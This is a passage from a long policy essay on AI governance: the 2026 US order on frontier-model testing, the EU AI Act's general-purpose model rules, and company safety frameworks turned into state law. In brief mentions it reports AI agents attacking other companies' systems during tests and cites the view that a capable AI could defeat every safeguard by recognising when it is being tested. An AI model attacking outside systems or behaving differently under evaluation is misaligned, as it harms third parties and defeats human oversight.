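The chip controls proved harder to remove, partly because both parties in Congress supported them. But the administration closed the NSC directorate that had designed them, and the Commerce bureau that enforces them lost at least 30% of its staff working on export control policy and licences. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, after banning those sales earlier in the year.

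Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had taken the case directly to the president. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded much like the company's private talking points. Nvidia had lobbied the Biden administration hard but with little success, because its arguments had to get past officials who knew the subject well. With those officials gone, one persuasive visitor could achieve more, since a policy that depends on a few well-placed people can lose its defenders in a single round of dismissals.

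### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks and using the results to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

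PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* overstates the similarity when it says the arrangement closely mirrors Biden's. Biden's order required companies to report on their training and tests, while Trump's invites them to lend the government a model and covers only cyber risks. Still, the administration had taken office promising to remove such oversight and was now introducing some.

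Anthropic's release of its Mythos model in April did the most to change the White House's mind. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial system, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was receptive. Sacks, the leading opponent of AI regulation in the White House, had left for an outside advisory council earlier in the year. His allies remained and were still pressing for federal law to override state AI rules, which a December 2025 order had directed officials to challenge.

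In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to see Trump sign a nearly identical draft of the order, then abruptly called off the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Sacks and Elon Musk had reportedly lobbied against the draft. The signed version cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom agencies must consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks then presented the shorter period as a decisive improvement. Ball called the order "a fairly major win for the safety contingent", as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

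That contingent worked inside the administration, and there is little sign that outside safety groups shaped the text. The text omits the dangers those groups stress most, biological weapons and loss of control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about superintelligence, thought the draft was probably worse than no order. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, welcomed the order but wanted the testing to be more open and led by a civilian agency, with the intelligence agencies still involved.

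The outside proposal closest to the order may be one of Ball's. The James Madison Institute records that Ball and Kevin Frazier had argued that labs should voluntarily share models with the Commerce Department's testing centre a few weeks before releasing them. Yet Ball opposed the order, mainly because of its secrecy. He objected that if the thresholds are classified, researchers at the labs cannot know whether the order covers the model they are training.

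Earlier advocates had an indirect effect. The testing centre is the renamed American AI Safety Institute, which began as a copy of the British one. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the American institute early access to models since 2024, so officials who wanted a response to Mythos could extend an existing practice. But this White House seems unlikely to have done so without Mythos.

The order gave agencies two months to design the new process, but the Commerce Department acted sooner. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew the models until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. It called the decision arbitrary and added that the government's bad relations with Anthropic made it hard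 to tell whether this was a safety measure or a punishment. No advocate is known to have asked for the restriction, which the department improvised using the branch of law that the CSET group had stretched to cover AI chips. Anthropic had supported the chip controls.

Two weeks later, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that pressure from the administration had led it to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations vetted by the government. In August officials finished the framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

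### Working inside or campaigning outside

AI safety advocates disagree about how much of their effort should go into this kind of quiet work. Those who favour it point out that three or four people may decide a government's position on a given question. An adviser who helps an official with an immediate problem may get a call when a more important question comes up, while one who opens with a speech about extinction may not get a second meeting. Insiders can also win modest measures, such as incident reporting or whistleblower protection, that campaigners for a worldwide ban tend to neglect. In experiments by Camp and colleagues, legislators responded to their own caucus's staff but not to outside lobbyists, which supports this view.

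Supporters of public campaigns, such as ControlAI in Britain, reply that insiders can ask only for what officials already find acceptable. When an official document adopts an adviser's wording, the adviser may only have guessed what officials were going to write. An adviser who wants to stay welcome also has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Because the work is private, outsiders cannot criticise it, so a bad adviser may do damage for years without being corrected.

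A technical disagreement underlies this. Insiders tend to believe that each added safeguard reduces the risk, even if every safeguard is imperfect. If four safeguards each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 cases. Many campaigners think a highly capable AI system could defeat every safeguard by the same means, such as recognising when people are testing it. The chance of all four failing together would then be closer to one in ten. Anyone who believes this will see little value in securing a fifth safeguard and much more in stopping the system's development.

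Campos and Schiff describe the movement against extreme AI risk as an elite-led project, closer to the nuclear safety community than to the mass movements on climate change or animal welfare, and think it has much to learn from those mass movements. The American record supports part of that advice. The advisers of 2021 to 2023 achieved more than any public campaign on AI had by then, but few voters had heard of the 2023 order, so revoking it did Trump no visible political harm. The secrecy also hurt the advisers' cause, because Cruz and other opponents could easily build a story around the funding network.

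Public concern would not have been enough either. When Mythos alarmed the White House in 2026, the drafters of its response had to decide who would test the models, which dangers to test for, and whether outsiders would see the results. Advocates of civilian-led testing and published thresholds had few allies among the drafters, and the response included neither measure.

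## How general-purpose models came under the EU AI Act

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order in one day, but no European leader could do the same to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and changing it takes a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. Voters elect the Parliament, while the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments, and its presidency passes to a different country every six months. Parliament and the Council each amend the Commission's draft, then settle their differences in closed negotiations called trilogues.

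The Commission's draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Advocates, governments and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) added them over more than two and a half years, and nearly lost them in the final month.

### A draft about uses

The Commission published its draft in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the draft would have banned some practices and regulated others by adapting a system from EU product safety law, in which companies must show that a product meets the rules. The rules were stricter or looser depending on what the software was for. A system that screened job applicants would face heavy duties and a spam filter would not. This works for software with one purpose, but a single language model can screen applicants, filter spam and do thousands of other things, and its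 developer may not know how each customer uses it.

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 pause letter, raised this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT. Other groups did too, according to Risto Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Uuk heads the institute's European policy work, so he has a stake in this account. He also co-wrote the 2019 essay on AI policymaking with Perry.

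Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, produced the first text on general-purpose AI systems in November 2021. Uuk calls it the earliest hint that these systems needed separate treatment, but the text in effect exempted them. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the law, and the duties would fall on whoever put it to a regulated use. In an online discussion of the text, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, people worried about advanced AI disagreed about whether the exemption was good. One thought that no rules were better than unsuitable ones. Another objected that developers could avoid checks on the systems that most needed them, but saw that a separate article would make it easier to add requirements later.

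France took over the presidency of the EU Council in January 2022. On 17 May, the governments discussed a French draft that defined general-purpose systems and set requirements for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Presidencies broker compromises among all the governments, so the draft did not necessarily reflect France's own position, and eighteen months later France was trying to remove rules of this kind.

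The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones but leave the Commission to work out the details after the law had passed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that this postponement followed intense lobbying by large technology companies. ChatGPT had come out only a week before the Council adopted its position. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later said the apparently sudden arrival of such systems had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios", as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*.

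### Parliament after ChatGPT

Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the debate more urgent. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work as rapporteurs, the MEPs responsible for steering a bill. In March 2023 they proposed to classify as high-risk any system that could produce complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that the proposal would cover many activities that carried no risk.

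Companies objected as well. Microsoft told the Commission that month that regulation should address the risk of applications and not the technology, which was the logic of the 2021 draft. That approach would place most duties on the businesses that build products on a model, and few on the company that trained it.

Parliament's June position was narrower than the rapporteurs' proposal and no longer treated general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A new Article 28b would have required developers of foundation models to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil society network, thought even these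 rules covered general-purpose systems only to a limited extent. A Stanford study found that most developers did not yet comply with them.

The companies sent their most senior people to Europe. Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. Meta gave governments a 134-page table in which it set out the three institutions' versions side by side and added its own wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market.

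In a count published in November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, of which 84 (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group later put the corporate share for the year at 78%, perhaps because the first count missed the final weeks. It also counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered by mid-October. Two-thirds were with industry, up from 56% over 2019–2022, and about a tenth were with civil society, down from 13%.

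Those figures come from a campaign group that used public records but sorted the lobbyists into categories itself. They show a large imbalance in access but are weak evidence of influence. Meetings with MEPs peaked in March 2023, yet three months later Parliament adopted duties that the same companies opposed. The count also leaves out meetings in national capitals, where the most effective lobbying of 2023 took place.

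### The three-country paper

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering several tiers of rules, with outside audits for "very capable foundation models". The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, estimated that about ten developers would fall into the top tier. Google asked governments to reject that tier, comparing it to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing the car.

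Then some European governments turned against the rules. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded that spring, had 22 employees and hoped to become a European rival to OpenAI. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who as France's digital minister in 2022 had said "we need more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a French public ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, and his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million.

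O's main contribution was to frame the issue as protecting European industry from Google and Microsoft. Those companies could complain about the cost of the rules, but a French start-up was much better placed to make this argument, and President Emmanuel Macron was receptive. After a dinner at the Élysée Palace, the founder of another start-up marvelled that the state had announced something based on his suggestion within a week. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. It argued in its lobbying papers for regulating applications but not models, and the German government took up the same position.

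In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in an informal joint paper. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance.

The paper threatened the rules because of how the Council votes. Four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more country, of any size. Parliament would not accept a law that left models out, and the European elections of June 2024 were approaching, so a deadlock could have prevented the entire Act from passing. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that, days before what might be the final trilogue, the three governments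 still did not support the Spanish presidency's compromise.

### What the December deal contained

Spain's draft, dated 28 November, gave the three governments part of what they wanted. Developers could demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that they would help write (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). But the Commission would have to approve the code, and a developer who ignored it would have to meet the legal duties another way. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise developers.

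The draft also set heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The thresholds for identifying them were more than 10^26 FLOP of training computation and at least 10,000 registered business users.

The negotiators settled the rules on models in the first session of the last trilogue, which began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours. They agreed on the rest of the Act on 9 December. The final law is stricter than the Spanish draft in some respects and looser in others. It lowered the threshold for the heavier duties to 10^25 FLOP of training computation, a tenth of the figure in the draft. It made the number of business users one of the factors the Commission may consider when it designates other models. It requires developers to evaluate only models with systemic risk, whereas the draft would have required them to evaluate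 every general-purpose model.

| Type of model | Main duties in the final law |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Free and open-source models without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Models with systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties for general-purpose models, plus evaluation and adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

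Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the three governments' demand for codes of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the companies, because the deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and because only GPT-4 was then above the threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

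Both accounts are defensible because they start from different texts. The companies won a good deal compared with Parliament's version of June 2023, but lost compared with the three-country paper, since the duties are binding and carry fines. The threshold was never going to cover only GPT-4 for long, because developers were using more computation every year.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral, which raised the suspicion that Mistral, the champion of European sovereignty, had been lobbying for an American company. Green MEPs asked the Commission to look into it. People involved in the negotiations had noticed the large American firms lobbying less towards the end, but the firms may simply have seen that France and Germany were making their case for them.

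### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to the code, so the argument continued during its drafting. Thirteen independent experts led the work from September 2024 in four working groups, and about 1,000 companies, civil society groups and academics commented. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had signed both 2023 open letters. The chairs presented *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March and asked for comments by the 30th.

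That pace favoured organisations with specialist staff. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants welcomed the openness of the process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. Others alleged favouritism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that in April, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl said technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

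Some of those companies were still unhappy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. A company can win changes and still dislike the result, so Meta's complaint does not refute the allegation of privileged access. Comparing the successive drafts with the companies' requests, clause by clause, would be a better test.

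The experts' final text, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The copyright chapter includes a commitment to respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting training data, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for their developers to have a safety framework like those several had already published voluntarily.

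More than 20 companies have signed the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 29 European experts on AI policy, few of them from industry. The experts broadly agreed that the success of AI regulation would depend more on enforcement than on a law's original scope. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes, take a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide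 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

The AI Office, which has more than 125 staff, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission confirmed it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI agents, including the one on Hugging Face.

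These inquiries exposed a gap in the law. The agents had attacked other companies' systems during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The courts may have to decide. The gap dates from the drafting, when Spain's compromise excluded research, development and prototyping before release. Microsoft had asked for something similar that September, but its request may have had no effect, because EU product law normally applies only once a product goes on sale.

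The Commission had meanwhile proposed loosening other parts of the Act in a package of changes to EU digital laws, published on 19 November 2025. The legislators separated the AI part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, so that it could take effect before the next deadlines in August 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The Omnibus moved the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. It also tightened some rules, giving the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

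Campaigners blamed the package on lobbying. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying grew from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's papers and finds several close matches in the wording on data protection. But legislators have not yet passed the part of the package that contains the data protection proposals, so these matches are weak evidence that lobbying shaped the AI changes that became law.

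The Omnibus did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Leicht had seen the rest of the Act as a burden on the advocates of these rules, but so far the rules for models, which were added late, have stayed on schedule, while the original rules on high-risk uses have been delayed. One likely reason is that the rules on high-risk uses affect many European businesses, while the strictest rules on models apply to a few large developers, most of them American. Most of those developers had also already signed a code setting out how to comply.

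### ChatGPT or the advocates?

ChatGPT's launch cannot fully explain the rules on models, and it probably explains their strength better than the idea behind them. The Future of Life Institute had described the gap in 2021, and the Slovenian and French presidencies had both drafted text on general-purpose systems before the launch. Even earlier, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had asked a Commission expert group to draw red lines for AI systems that people could no longer understand or control, without much success. But the Slovenian text exempted general-purpose systems, and the Council's position of December 2022 left the details to the Commission. Parliament added duties for the models themselves after the launch.

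Britain and the United States had ChatGPT and the same open letters, but neither passed a national law on the most capable models, so ChatGPT alone was not enough. The EU already had a bill halfway through its legislature, and its MEPs and officials had spent months on the problem. This fits Kingdon's claim that a proposal has to exist before attention arrives. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the Act would probably have passed with the Council's weaker clause, and advocates would have had to persuade the Commission to reopen it.

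People with opposite views of the law agree that ChatGPT mattered. Mazzini, who has become a critic, blames it for some of the Act's faults, and Uuk, who defends the result, says it made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". As a drafter of the law, Mazzini may prefer to blame events for its flaws, while Uuk, as an advocate, may want credit for having seen the problem first. The dated Council texts support Uuk's claim that the subject was already under discussion, but they do not show that his institute put it on the agenda.

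Uuk credits the institute only in general terms. The institute wanted the law to cover general-purpose models, and the law does, but Uuk does not point to a clause that it alone had requested. The other side's requests are easier to trace. Macron had publicly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, and LAION, a German non-profit, had also campaigned on open source, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes. The final Act partly exempts open-source developers. Microsoft had opposed requiring developers to use independent experts, and Spain's compromise did not require it, although the AI Office now asks companies about outside evaluation. The companies lost on copyright. Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires a summary of training content.

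Cédric O fits the definition of a policy entrepreneur better than most people involved, since he staked his reputation on reversing a position he had held in office and assembled a coalition of 150 companies to support the new one. His influence on the outcome is less clear, because the French government wanted a national AI industry regardless of his lobbying, and he did not get general-purpose models removed from the Act.

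Benifei and Tudorache may have the strongest individual claim to have influenced the outcome on the other side. They put duties for general-purpose AI at the centre of Parliament's debate in March 2023, and Parliament's negotiators refused to drop them in November, when three of the EU's largest governments wanted them removed. But rapporteurs are supposed to defend Parliament's text, and by then dropping the rules would have meant explaining to voters why Europe's AI law did not cover ChatGPT.

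## Company safety policies as a model for law

The safety frameworks that the EU's Code of Practice calls for began as voluntary company policies that set out which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they were found. That makes them the main test in AI of the strategy Mintrom calls leading by example. A research group proposed the idea, and two years later California enacted it into law without its most demanding part.

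### How a safety framework works

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. It credited much of the thinking to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for help with the framing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that each developer state how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or improving its models until the protections caught up.

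A policy of this kind has five parts. The developer names the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue (limits), describes what its safeguards can handle (protections), and tests its models for early signs of danger (evaluation). It also commits to a course of action if a model passes a limit before the safeguards are ready, which may mean a pause (response), and explains how others can check that it follows the policy (accountability).

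METR's main example is biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous one today, and a future model might guide a person without that expertise through the steps. The developer tests its models for this ability. If a model has it, the developer must prevent users from getting such help, for instance by monitoring use and training the model to refuse. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to bypass the other restrictions. A developer that cannot prevent misuse may not deploy the model, even internally, and one that cannot protect the weights must stop developing further models with this ability until its security improves.

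Anthropic's safety policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

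METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that makes a developer stop only if tests find a danger. But the rule depends on tests that are accurate enough to show whether there is a danger, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building them.

### From Anthropic to Seoul

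Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR published its proposal. The policy covered catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and welcomed the British government's support for the idea.

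OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both companies were following its example. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way this happens. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it.

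Anthropic probably doesn't deserve all the credit, however. METR had been consulting several parties, and politicians took up the idea almost as soon as companies did. METR's proposal already cites discussions of responsible scaling in a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore had reason to expect governments to ask for something similar.

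At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This turned one company's policy into an international norm, but no government could punish a company that broke the promise. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks by March 2026, including Anthropic. By that count, at least four of the original signatories had missed the deadline by more than a year.

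### What the laws took from the policies

The clearest evidence of a link between company safety policies and legislation comes from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's 2025 law, SB 53. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary safety commitments, and stated that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Codifying them was meant to hold all the large developers to the same standard.

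A politician who wants a governor's signature has good reason to present a bill as requiring what companies already do. Wiener's office also credited an expert working group that the governor had convened. But the group had itself relied on reports by OpenAI and Anthropic of worrying jumps in what their models could do, which the companies had been testing for under their safety policies. The policies therefore gave legislators evidence of the danger as well as a model for the rules.

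New York and Illinois passed similar laws. Anthropic says the principles behind its safety policy and others like it helped inform early AI legislation, and Williams and Freund call these policies a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

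The states copied only part of this model. Their laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. METR's proposal was more demanding because it expected developers to say when they would stop. None of the three state laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

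The legislators went further than the companies in another respect. The Illinois law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, a far lower threshold than the one in Anthropic's first policy. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require annual audits by independent third parties.

Companies then began to write policies to fit the laws. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". Its announcement names California's law and the EU Code. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq interprets the document as designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose House of Representatives passed its bill also on 28 May. The three laws are similar enough that one document could serve for all of them.

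OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework also shows that legal rules can restore something a company has removed. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics said OpenAI had quietly dropped manipulation from the risks covered by its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU Code lists the same four areas for developers to assess, so OpenAI probably included manipulation because of the Code.

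### Low scores and a dropped promise

Company safety policies will persuade legislators as a model for law only if they work, and outside reviewers have rated them poorly. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 59%. These scores depend on SaferAI's view of what good risk management requires, and a different rater might give higher ones. But the 59% counts only practices that some company had already adopted, so feasibility alone does not explain why the highest score was so low.

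Anthropic has admitted to some lapses. In the first year it finished some evaluations three days late and had unclear documentation procedures, according to AI Productivity. Anthropic said this posed little risk, which seems reasonable for a three-day delay. It matters more that the public had to rely on Anthropic to report the lapses.

The most serious evidence against the frameworks is Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which Karnofsky led. The previous May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The revision, Version 3.0, dropped that language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations now include protecting model weights against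 theft by hostile states, which Anthropic had earlier presented as its own commitment for more capable models.

Anthropic explained that part of its original plan had failed. It had expected that when a model passed one of the thresholds, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, and passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

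Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and no single company could implement some of the safeguards it had planned for later models. RAND had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it stopped and its competitors continued, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

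Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a commitment to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports include models it uses only internally when these pose significant extra risks. It also publishes a list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that the promise to pause had always had an escape clause. From the second version of the policy, this clause let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had passed a threshold, since the admission could have forced it to pause.

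They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports, and that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". Outsiders review those reports only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would publish a case that the risks were acceptable. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Within months, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the higher threshold seemed to have been crossed already. This is uncertain,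 because METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and used a different baseline from the threshold's. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its list, but no longer to make the case that the risks are acceptable.

The record is mixed evidence for leading by example. Anthropic showed that a company could adopt serious safeguards against misuse for biological weapons and keep selling its models, but it was unwilling to promise to stop alone. That unwillingness is a reason to doubt voluntary policies. It is also an argument for a law, because a legal duty to stop would apply to Anthropic's competitors as well.

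### Who writes the standard

Critics of this route into law object that companies are writing the standard they will later be held to. A developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, and a law that requires it to follow its own framework gives it a reason to promise little. Less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond the law, so the more ambitious commitments are in the document regulators are less likely to enforce.

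The objection is stronger when companies also want to limit what states can add. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for writing the approach of the state laws into federal law and then overriding the states. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the three states' legislation as progress towards a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026). If Congress followed the blueprint, that baseline could also become the most that states can require. OpenAI also supported a separate Illinois bill to limit AI companies' liability for mass casualties. A critic quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* called the bill a "safe harbor".

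METR anticipated part of this objection, writing in 2023 that regulation should not simply copy the companies' policies and that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves. But the policies could provide practice, leaving regulators with tests that somebody had tried and experienced people to hire. When readers complained that METR seemed to be offering the policies as a good substitute for regulation, it revised the text to say that it did not intend them as one, "now or in the future".

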